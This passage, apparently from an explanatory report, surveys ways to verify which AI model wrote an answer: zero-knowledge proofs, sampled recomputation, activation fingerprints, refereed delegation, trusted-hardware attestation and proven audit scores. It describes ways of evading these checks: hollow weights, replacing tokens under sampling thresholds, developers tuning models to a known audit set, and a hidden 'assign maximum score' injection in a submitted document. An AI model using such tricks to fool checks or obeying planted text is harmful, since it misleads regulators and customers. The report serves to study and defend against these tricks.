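Between the multiplications, the model applies functions that are hard to express as addition and multiplication, such as one that pushes negative numbers towards zero. With whole numbers, the possible inputs are limited, so the proof system can list each one beside its correct output in a table. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

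Suppose the table has three rows, encoded as the numbers 10, 20 and 30, and the prover looked up 20, 30 and 20. It declares how often it used each row, and the verifier picks a random z and checks that

1/(z − 20) + 1/(z − 30) + 1/(z − 20) = 0/(z − 10) + 2/(z − 20) + 1/(z − 30).

If the prover had used a made-up entry, 25, the left side would contain 1/(z − 25) with no matching term on the right, and the two sides would differ for almost every z.

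Remainders cause trouble here too, because a made-up entry used exactly p times would add p/(z − 25), which counts as zero. A large model does enough lookups for this to be possible. Solberg calculates that a text of 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups in a model with 32 billion parameters, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups that are each smaller than p.

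The prover repeats all this for every layer and commits to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, so that it can't change them undetected. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the proof must show that the token in the answer scored highest.

### How much computation a proof takes

Early systems could prove runs of only small models in reasonable time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that ZKML, from 2024, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. It also reports that zkLLM, from the same year, proved a run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 803 seconds on one GPU.

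Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and then has to destroy them, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a framework that doesn't need one. Neither do FlashProve and Sable, which build their commitments from hashes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released FlashProve at the start of November 2026. It developed the system with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and at StarkWare, which specialises in cryptographic proofs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", meaning it uses only part of its network (about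 17 billion parameters) for each token. FlashProve works only with models of this kind.

On one H100, a GPU common in data centres, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. It handles windows of up to 1,024 tokens, including both the question and the answer. The proof for such a window is about 19 MB, and an ordinary CPU can check it in about 17 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would prove that many in about nine seconds, but it processes windows in batches of 24, so a customer might wait nearly four minutes for a proof.

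The provider spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment before the first proof. It must prepare a new one after about 16 million requests, because the random numbers that hide the weights protect only a limited number of proofs.

Producing a proof still takes far more computation than producing the answer. In Anthropic's tests, FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, took to read a prompt. At the heaviest load, it used about 94 times as much. Writing an answer usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio for a complete request is probably somewhat lower.

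Sable, also from November 2026, performs similarly. Solberg measured it mainly on Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software. At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, although some of that gain presumably comes from newer hardware. Its proofs are larger than FlashProve's, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, but it can handle texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

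A start-up called Attestable claims comparable speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second on one H100, though for a different model from FlashProve's, and labels them alpha results. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes the company's launch in August 2026, when it announced $20 million in funding and claimed to have made practical a kind of proof that people had considered impossible. Like the others, Attestable proves a whole-number version of the model's multiplications. It hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't check its speeds.

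The time and cost are manageable for the lender. If each of its 1,048,576 emails filled one 1,024-token window, FlashProve would need about 113 days on one H100 to make all the proofs. At Sable's price for a 4,096-token request, the total would be about $67,000. But a company that serves a large share of the world's chatbot users would need, at Anthropic's ratio, 72 GPUs making proofs for every GPU reading prompts.

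The ratio may well keep falling. Bing-Jyue Chen, a developer of ZKML, described at a 2026 workshop how several groups had narrowed the gap over the previous two years. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on the meeting, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic doesn't maintain, and Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

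### The model in the proof and the model in use

All of these proofs concern the integer version of a model, while companies normally serve the floating-point original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the FlashProve researchers tested how much this matters. They compared 192 replies that ordinary floating-point software had produced from the original model with the integer version's choices. None matched the integer version's top choice at every position.

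FlashProve's integer version and the original usually agree about the most likely next token. On two sets of ordinary text, they disagreed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. But if each token has a 93.2% chance of matching, and the chances are independent, a 100-token reply will match completely less than once in a thousand tries. A mismatch therefore wouldn't show a customer that anyone had swapped the model.

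FlashProve offers a looser policy, under which a token passes if the integer version scores it highly enough. Ordinary replies can pass, depending on the limits the provider sets. But a different model or a member of the lender's staff could also write text that passes, if the committed model would have given that text a high enough probability. As Ticong points out, the check doesn't establish how the text came about.

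The lender could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to its customers. Solberg wrote software to do this for Sable and compared it with a common 8-bit floating-point version of the same model. The integer version generated text slightly faster when handling one request at a time, but at 79% of the floating-point version's speed when handling 32 at once, and it was much slower at processing prompts. Accuracy also fell slightly. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points below the originals on two larger tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

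The way one of the models answered changed more than the average scores suggest. On the mathematics test, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while the integer version began 527 that way. Answers in that style were wrong more often. The rounding caused this change without anyone intending it or tampering with the model. An auditor who had tested only the original would have measured habits that the integer version doesn't fully share, so if the proofs are going to be about the integer version, the auditor has to test that version too.

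### Which words, and from what input

A valid proof may cover only a small part of an answer. By default, FlashProve checks only the last token in the window. Suppose the assistant writes, "You can repay the loan early without a fee." A proof for the word "fee" shows that the committed model would produce "fee" after the text before it. The proof treats the earlier words as input, so another model could have written them. FlashProve can also check every token in a reply, but it then uses the looser policy. The researchers found no measurable loss of speed when they tried this.

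A proof also needs to cover where the answer ends. If the full answer was "You can repay the loan early if you pay a fee of £200", someone could cut it off after "early", and FlashProve would accept the shortened answer. A Sable proof covers every generated token and the rule for when to stop. It also covers sampling, in which the model picks at random among likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. The random choices must follow from a number that the customer supplies, so the lender can't generate twenty answers and prove the one it likes best.

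The lender's assistant bases its answer on both the customer's question and standing instructions that she never sees, so x in the statement F(x) = y has to include those instructions. Song notes that FlashProve and the earlier systems make no provision for hidden instructions, so the lender would have to show them to anyone who wanted to check a proof. The lender might not want to do that if the instructions tell the assistant to recommend the five-year loan whenever it can.

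### Whose commitment?

Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, because a dishonest lender could commit to a cheap model, describe it as the audited one, and supply a valid proof with every answer. In Sable, the commitment is a Merkle root, so anyone can check it for an openly available model by recomputing it from the published weights. The lender's weights are private, so its customers would depend on someone who had seen them, such as the auditor.

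Even the size of the committed model is weak evidence of its capability. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider publishes the architecture of a large model but fills much of it with zeros or other trivial weights. The proofs are still valid because the answers do come from the committed weights, but customers are effectively using a much smaller model than they think.

The software that checks the proofs must also be correct. Anthropic's researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and reveals nothing about the weights' values. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only the statements the soundness theorem covers. Customers would normally use a faster C++ verifier, which agreed with the slow one on every test proof but has no such guarantee.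 According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system.

The zero-knowledge guarantee doesn't cover the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

### Proving the model that companies actually serve

Song, an independent researcher, has tried to remove the integer version with a system called FlashProve-Next. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the system is not an Anthropic product.

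In Song's scheme, the provider runs its ordinary floating-point software and records the numbers that pass between operations. After finishing the answer, it commits to the record, and a hash of that commitment selects a few hundred operations and tokens to check. For each selected operation, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and accepts a difference no larger than rounding could cause. Since every check starts from recorded inputs, small differences don't build up from one layer to the next, much as replaying a short interval limits them in proof-of-learning.

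Checking only a sample reduces the work but limits how much cheating the proof can rule out. If a provider fakes half of the computation, each random check has a one-half chance of missing the fake part, so 105 checks will all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴¹. Song uses three groups of 105 checks.

With the default thresholds, though, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. In a 200-token answer, it could replace 99 tokens, and a single replacement is enough to turn "a fee applies" into "no fee applies". Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work, and would still allow 19 replacements in the same answer.

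The thresholds are meant to catch a provider that saves money by using a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely or skipping layers, all of which affect a large share of the computation. Song lists small changes to the text among the things the system does not protect against, along with some shortcuts that exploit the checks themselves. Song estimates that one of these shortcuts could avoid about 70% of the work of reading a long prompt. The thresholds may be acceptable to customers worried about paying for a model they didn't get, but they are poorly suited to the lender's regulator, who cares whether the words about the fee came from the audited model.

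In tests on a model with 600 million parameters, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attempts at cheating, which included altered weights, skipped layers and changed hidden instructions. Each proof took around 570 seconds to make, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. To reduce the total proving time, Song proposes proving only a random 1% of answers. The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones it must prove. This would soon catch a provider that cheated all the time, but one that altered a single email would have a 99% chance of not having to prove that answer.

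Song has not yet produced a complete proof for a large private model. The test on a 30-billion-parameter model used public weights and did not link the checked computation to the answer the customer received. The mathematical argument that the newest version does not leak secret information is also unfinished.

### Valid proofs of bad answers

Anthropic suggests several uses for provable inference, according to Infobae. Outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, and a company could detect that someone had compromised its server. Regulators could enforce a rule that only approved models may serve customers. A software company could prove that a particular model had reviewed its code for security flaws.

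In the code review, a valid proof would show the customer which model gave the answer and that the model's computation was correct, but not that the code was safe. The model might have missed the flaw, or the company might have rephrased its question until the model replied that the code was safe, and then published the proof for that reply alone.

Suppose the lender's assistant falsely tells a customer that she can miss two payments without any effect on her credit record. If the committed model wrote that sentence, the proof will still verify, because its equations cover the multiplications, the table lookups and the choice of each token, and none of them contains the terms of her loan.

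A customer could use such a proof in a complaint, because the lender could no longer claim that her screenshot was forged or that another model wrote the email. A regulator with a valid proof for each of the lender's million emails would know which model wrote them, but would still have to read them to find the ones that misled customers.

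## Cheaper checks on which model ran: recomputation and trusted hardware

Proving that the committed model wrote an email takes dozens of times as much computation as writing it. The lender's regulator can learn almost as much with less computation if it trusts either an auditor or the company that made the lender's processors. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run some of the questions through the model again and compare the answers. Alternatively, the processors can use a built-in key to sign a statement about which model the server loaded.

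### Rerunning a random sample

To prepare for recomputation, the lender logs each question, the standing instructions, the answer and the settings, including the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices among likely tokens. Each night the lender puts the day's records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The auditor picks records at random only after the root is published, and the lender hands them over with their Merkle proofs. The root already commits the lender to its answers, so the lender can't use the right model only for the emails the auditor will check.

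Suppose the lender uses a cheaper model for a fraction f of its replies. One random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The auditor therefore catches at least one substituted reply with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1% and the auditor makes 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result is almost the same whether the lender sent a hundred thousand emails or a billion, but it depends heavily on f. If the lender substitutes one reply in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95%. If the lender altered only one of its 1,048,576 emails, 300 checks would have about a one in 3,500 chance of including it.

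Recomputation can also reveal honest mistakes that a hash of the weights would miss. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens, and the model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. Because the fault was in token selection, the weights would presumably have passed an integrity check throughout.

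The sampling formula assumes that a single check can distinguish the right model from a substitute. This is hard because the right model may give different answers to the same input.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Karvonen and colleagues recount that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The model was set to always pick the highest-scoring token, so the differences did not come from random sampling.

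The cause is the same rounding that makes training hard to replay. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines traced most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The software splits a long sum differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. A customer who asks the same question at a busy time and a quiet time may therefore get two different answers.

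Mixture-of-experts models use only some parts of their network, called experts, for each token. Each expert may accept only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so one customer's message can affect which experts process another's, which can also change the output. Using a different type of GPU can alter the output too.

### Making the rerun exact

Thinking Machines wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical results, but the server processed about 61.5% fewer tokens per second. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when one request out of 11 needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.

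Newer systems make answers repeatable with less slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast routines and instead controls the shape of each batch, partly by padding it. Its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than with routines like those from Thinking Machines. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that repeatable answers took only about 1.8% longer. These figures come from different models, machines and baselines, so the lender would have to measure the slowdown on its own server.

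It would also have to test whether the answers are repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, by varying the batch size, the way the server split long prompts and its reuse of earlier work. Both programs produced mismatched token scores. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched token for token, although the model, input and seed were the same.

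Another approach lets the server run normally and logs enough about the conditions to recreate them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that this can reproduce outputs from Nvidia hardware exactly if the software avoids floating-point "atomic" operations. The log must include the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the provider split the model between GPUs, and the batch size at every step. Tens to hundreds of CPUs running continuously could then check enough samples for strong statistical assurance, regardless of how much output the provider's GPUs produce.

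*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more things to record, including the order of requests and the contents of the server's caches. Even recording all of them doesn't guarantee an exact match, but it makes a failed replay easier to diagnose.

An auditor with different hardware could use integer arithmetic. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical output hashes from an Apple chip and an AMD server processor for a small language model. The lender would then have to serve an integer version of its model, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) keeps floating-point numbers and obtains identical results across three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only for the model's linear layers.

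### Telling rounding from cheating

If an exact match isn't possible, the auditor has to decide whether a difference is small enough to be rounding error. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which uses the seed to make that decision.

Many programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so an auditor who knows it can reproduce them. Suppose "may" scores 2.0 and "will" scores 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 to "may" and 0.9 to "will". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should write "will". If the lender's email has "may" there, that word's total is 0.3 short of the highest. Rounding might explain a shortfall of 0.001, but rarely one of 0.3. The auditor averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

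The auditor runs the question and the finished email through the model together instead of writing the email again. This often processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing them. One difference also doesn't affect the comparison of later words, because the auditor's model predicts each word from the words the lender sent before it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. They also simulated various kinds of cheating and measured how well the scores separated these from honest runs at thresholds that would flag at most 1% of honest batches. When the weights were rounded to 4 bits, separation was above 0.999 within 300 tokens, roughly one email, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits was a subtler change that typically took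 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. That could be 17 emails, and the auditor would learn that something was wrong with the group but not which emails were affected.

The method performed worst on a mixture-of-experts model when the honest runs came from more than one type of GPU. It couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the model's output, though a version that gave more weight to rare large shortfalls could. For the same model, honest runs on one piece of software differed from the reference about as much as runs with the 8-bit working memory did, and the researchers left that software out of their main comparison. The specification should state how much a provider's version can differ and still count as the same model, because testing can't determine that limit.

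False alarms also affect the sampling formula. Suppose the auditor judges 300 emails separately, with a 1% chance of flagging each honest one. An honest lender then has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of at least one flag. A test with no false alarms would have the same chance of catching a lender that cheats on 1% of its emails. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of cheating. If the test flags every substitute, the auditor should expect about three flags from an honest lender and six from one that cheats on 1% of emails. With 3,000 emails, the expected numbers are 30 and 60, which are much harder to confuse. The auditor could also try to rerun the flagged emails exactly.

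### Fingerprints of the calculation

An auditor can check which model ran using fewer tokens if the provider shares values computed inside the model. In TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025), the provider sends a compressed record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, and the auditor recomputes these values and compares them. Activation-DiFR (Karvonen et al.) instead uses a random projection to compress all the values in a layer into a few numbers. It detected 4-bit weights with two tokens.

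Karvonen and colleagues report that their fingerprints need 25 to 75% less data than existing ones for the same accuracy. They also write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. When they calibrated the threshold for each model, however, TOPLOC's fingerprints revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens. Their method competes with TOPLOC, so an independent comparison would be useful.

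Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. An employee of the lender could type an email, run it through the right model and attach valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR would probably expose this, because a known seed almost fully determines the model's wording.

All of these methods require the auditor to have the model's weights. If a provider serves an openly available model, any customer with suitable hardware can be the auditor. She doesn't need a seed if she requests answers generated without random choices. However, a dishonest provider might use the right model only for such requests. The lender's weights are private, so its customers and regulator have to trust an auditor to report honestly, and the lender has to trust that auditor with its weights and its customers' emails.

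In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) propose a check for customers who can't run the model themselves. The customer hides three extra tokens in her prompt and encrypts it so that the provider can process it without reading it. A trusted party has already computed the model's scores for those tokens. In tests, GPU variation alone changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9, while every altered model changed them by at least 471, even when the alteration was a single step of further training. But the provider can skip part of the prompt and still pass if none of the skipped tokens are hidden ones. If it leaves out one token at random from a 100-token prompt with three hidden ones, it has a 97% chance of passing. The method also requires public weights, so it wouldn't suit the lender.

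### Opening a small part of the calculation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that the verifier can run without the full weights or a full proof. The lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights in advance. For each answer, it then uses a Merkle tree to commit to every intermediate number in the calculation.

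The verifier picks one number in the last layer at random and asks the lender to reveal the inputs and weights that produced it. For example, if the inputs were 4 and 3 and the weights were 0.5 and 2, the weighted sum should be 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 8. The verifier then picks one of those inputs at random, say the 3, and checks how the lender got it. The verifier repeats this until it reaches the customer's question.

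The check follows a whole path because two models of the same design often compute similar numbers in their early layers. A single check in those layers could easily pass even if the answer came from the wrong model.

Committing to the intermediate numbers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 5.8 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The older proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds for the same model on the same machine. The sampled proof is about 3.4 MB, roughly 19 times the size of zkLLM's.

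The method is fast because it checks only a small part of the computation. If the lender altered one of the 4,096 numbers in a layer, a single random path would have at most a one in 4,096 chance of finding the change. By the sampling formula, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it.

Anchuri and colleagues' main security claim covers a simpler kind of cheating, in which the provider runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's numbers. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found measurable differences along the paths they tested. They also tried to forge intermediate numbers that would pass, but none of about 3.5 million paths came close. Stronger attacks may exist, and Anchuri and colleagues leave open whether the method can protect a language model's answers against a provider that cheats in other ways.

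The method has two other drawbacks for the lender. Each proof reveals some of the weights, so proofs for a million emails would probably reveal nearly all of them. The verifier must choose the path after the lender commits to its numbers, so the lender can't attach a finished proof to an email. Anchuri and colleagues list a secure version without this exchange as an open problem.

*Seal, Then Sample* combines sampling with cryptographic proofs. In a test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the prover committed to 163 chunks of the calculation and proved five. An ordinary CPU checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. If only one chunk were false, a random choice of five would include it about 3% of the time. Committing and proving took 21 minutes, but running the model in whole-number form took another 13.5 hours, so checking a large model this way is still slow.

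### Two servers and a referee

In refereed delegation, two servers run the same model on the same question, and a referee does almost no work unless they disagree. Suppose the lender and an independent host give different answers, and the calculation has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. Each server commits to a list of its results, where each entry includes a hash of all earlier entries.

The referee compares the entries for step 524,288. If they match, the hashes show that the servers' results were the same up to that point, so the first difference comes later. If they don't match, it comes at that step or earlier. The referee keeps halving the range and after 20 rounds has found the first step where the results differ. Both servers have the same inputs to that step, so the referee can calculate it and see which server was wrong. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version of this procedure and prove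 that it always accepts the correct answer if at least one server is honest.

*Verde* (2025) applies the idea to both training and inference. It narrows a dispute to one step, then to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Rounding differences between GPUs might lead the referee to rule against an honest server, so Verde includes a library of operations that give bitwise identical results on different hardware. The total computation is at least twice, but less than ten times, that of running the model once.

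Both servers need the weights, but the referee needs only a commitment to them and the few weights used in the disputed step. If both servers give the same false answer, no dispute arises and the referee accepts it. A regulator should therefore ask who chose the second server's operator and who pays them.

### A signed report from the processor

Trusted hardware lets the lender keep its weights on its own server instead of giving an auditor a copy. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Even the machine's operating system can't read what is inside.

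*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how a research funder could use trusted hardware when an AI model helps score applications. Showing applicants the scoring rules would let them tailor their applications to the model, but they may still want evidence that the funder used the approved rules. The lender has a similar problem with its assistant's hidden instructions.

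As the environment starts, the processor hashes what it loads and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement. With two components, A and B, it might calculate m₁ = H(A) and then m₂ = H(m₁, B), where H is the hash function. Changing either component, or loading them in the opposite order, would change m₂. If the measured code loads the weights later, it has to check their hash before using them.

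In remote attestation, the regulator sends the server a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and that number, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The regulator checks the signature and certificates, compares the measurement with the approved one, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent. The number prevents the lender from replaying an old report while running something else.

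The report covers only the software that started, so a customer needs more evidence to link that software to the answer she received. In Bicakci's design, the software inside the environment signs each result along with hashes of the input and the measurement of the model and scoring rules. The lender could have its software sign a hash of the assistant's instructions too. An auditor could then confirm that the assistant used the approved instructions without the lender having to publish them.

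A signature can be valid even if the input was harmful. An applicant might hide "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page, and a borrower could do something similar in a payslip. Bicakci's system cleans each document before the model reads it, keeps hashes of both versions and records anything suspicious. If the cleaning missed the hidden text, the attestation would still be valid, because the approved model processed that document. Bicakci says that attestation doesn't certify that the model made a good decision.

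### Confidential GPUs and their makers

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them as well as the main processor. Some recent GPUs can exchange encrypted data with the processor and sign their own reports, but the regulator then has to trust the GPU's maker as well. Microsoft already offers a service of this general kind. According to Bicakci, it runs a language model inside an environment protected by Intel hardware and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and instructions.

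Attestation requires the server to hash the weights when it loads them and encrypt the data that moves between the processor and GPU, but nobody has to repeat or prove the calculation. In early benchmarks on Nvidia's H100, language models usually slowed down by less than 10%.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes current systems as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Two terabytes would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and presumably all of those GPUs and the connections between them would need protection.

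The guarantee also depends on the manufacturer's keys. Anyone who obtained them could sign a valid report for software that never ran. A government that suspects a foreign chipmaker of cooperating with its rivals may not accept the signature.

Someone with access to the machine may be able to obtain the keys used for attestation without the manufacturer's help. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory, and some of these attacks recovered such keys. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

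That reply is reasonable for a company that rents a cloud server and wants protection from other customers or from a cloud employee working remotely. It is less reassuring to the lender's regulator, because the lender is the party whose claims need checking and may keep the server in its own building. The regulator could require the lender to use an independent data centre or a tamper-evident enclosure. When the adversary is a government with large resources, the workshop report considers attestation from hardware in that government's own data centre insufficient on its own. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power consumption, which give a rougher picture but are harder to fake.

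The table compares recomputation and attestation with zero-knowledge proofs from the regulator's point of view.

| Method | Whom or what the regulator must trust | Cost | Who has the weights | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system, the software that checks it, and whoever vouches for the commitment | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference with FlashProve | Only the lender | The committed model, in its integer version, gives this output for this input |
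| Recomputation of a random sample | The auditor, and the completeness of the lender's log | One pass through the model for each sampled answer, plus any cost of making answers repeatable | The lender and the auditor | The sampled answers match the model's, exactly or within a set tolerance, so frequent substitution is unlikely |
| Remote attestation | The makers of the processor and GPU, and anyone with physical access to the server | Usually a small slowdown, but the lender needs suitable hardware | Only the lender, unless someone breaks the hardware's protection | Genuine hardware loaded the approved software and weights, and that software signed this answer |

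## Proofs that a model passed a test

A regulator may know which model wrote an email without knowing whether that model writes good emails. To find out, an auditor usually assembles a set of test inputs, called an audit set, and counts how many of the model's answers are acceptable. But when the weights are private, the developer often runs the test itself, and outsiders have to trust the score it reports.

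The lender could instead prove the assistant's score without revealing its weights. It would commit to the weights, run the assistant on the audit set, and prove that the committed model's answers earned that score.

### Proving a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented what they call the first end-to-end demonstration for arbitrary models. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer converts its model into a standard file format, and a program called ezkl builds a circuit from that file. The developer then runs the model on the audit set, makes a proof for each answer, and bundles the proofs into a certificate. Each proof includes a hash of the weights. A customer who later doubts an answer can ask for a proof of it and check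 that the hash matches the one in the certificate.

The developer has to decide how much the certificate reveals. The simplest bundle contains every answer, so anyone can recalculate the score, but a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, a further circuit can check all the proofs and reveal only the total. If three answers score 1, 1 and 0, outsiders learn that the model got two out of three, but not which two. South and colleagues point out that a proof of the total alone would hide that a face-recognition system with a good overall score works much better on white and male faces. An outsider could discover this from a full set of answers.

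These experiments used small models, including networks that recognize handwritten digits and nanoGPT, a language model that was run on a sample of programming problems. For the digit networks, the whole certificate took up less than 100 MB. Each token a language model generated needed its own proof, but several computers could make the proofs at the same time.

ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, it can prove properties of a model and its training data without revealing either, for instance in an audit for censorship or copyrighted material. ZkAudit handled MobileNet v2, an image-recognition network small enough to run on a phone, and a content-recommendation model. Another system, Arc, issues "receipts" for audits and is up to 10,000 times as fast as approaches that use hash-based commitments, but its receipts get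 longer as the auditor demands more statistical confidence.

Newer proof systems have made larger tests practical. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove the answers to 3,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours. The lender would do this once for each version of its assistant, no matter how many emails the assistant later wrote. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, where methods that need less computation can't match their guarantees.

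Those eight hours don't include the grading, which the lender also has to prove. For a multiple-choice test, the circuit only compares the model's choices with the correct ones and counts the matches. For questions about loans, the lender might need a second language model to judge the answers, and would have to prove that model's computation too.

### Running the test in trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the auditor, but the lender has to see the questions to run the model on them. An auditor who wants to keep the questions secret can use trusted hardware, as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the questions and the grading program. A server then starts an isolated environment and publishes a signed report of the software it loaded, along with a new encryption key. The lender uses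 the key to encrypt and send its weights, and the auditor does the same with the questions and grading program, so neither sees what the other sent.

The environment runs the test and releases a single result. It signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the weights, the questions and the grading program, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. Customers later talk to the assistant inside a similar environment, which starts only if the weights match the hash in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the question, the reply, the model and its test score. A customer who gets a terrible answer from a model with an excellent score can take that statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

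Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising, and replies to toxic messages. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model processed only 1.84 tokens per second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On an ordinary GPU, the same model processed 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. At those rates, a test of 900,000 tokens (3,000 questions at 300 tokens each) would take nearly six days and cost $52 in the enclave, or take about 75 minutes and cost $1 on the GPU.

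The paper's headline cost is 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches running the model on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Running it inside the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

They also had to round the weights to 4 bits to fit the model into the enclave. The rounded model got 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU. The design lets a developer test the rounded version but serve the full one, relying on a signed statement that the rounded version was made from the full one. This is risky because rounding can change a model's answers, as it did in Solberg's tests.

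Even for one version, the score depends partly on luck. The same rounded model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in three set-ups, because it generates text partly at random. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone can shift the result by about four percentage points either way. The signature guarantees that a particular run scored 51.4%, but the auditor has to work out how far that figure applies beyond that run.

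### Certified at 99%, right less than 30% of the time

A developer that sets out to pass the test is a much bigger problem than chance. In experiments published in July 2026, Luck and colleagues simulated a developer that saw the audit set before committing to a model and used it to choose training data. This let the developer prove that its model was over 99% accurate on the audit set, even though the model got less than 30% of fresh samples right.

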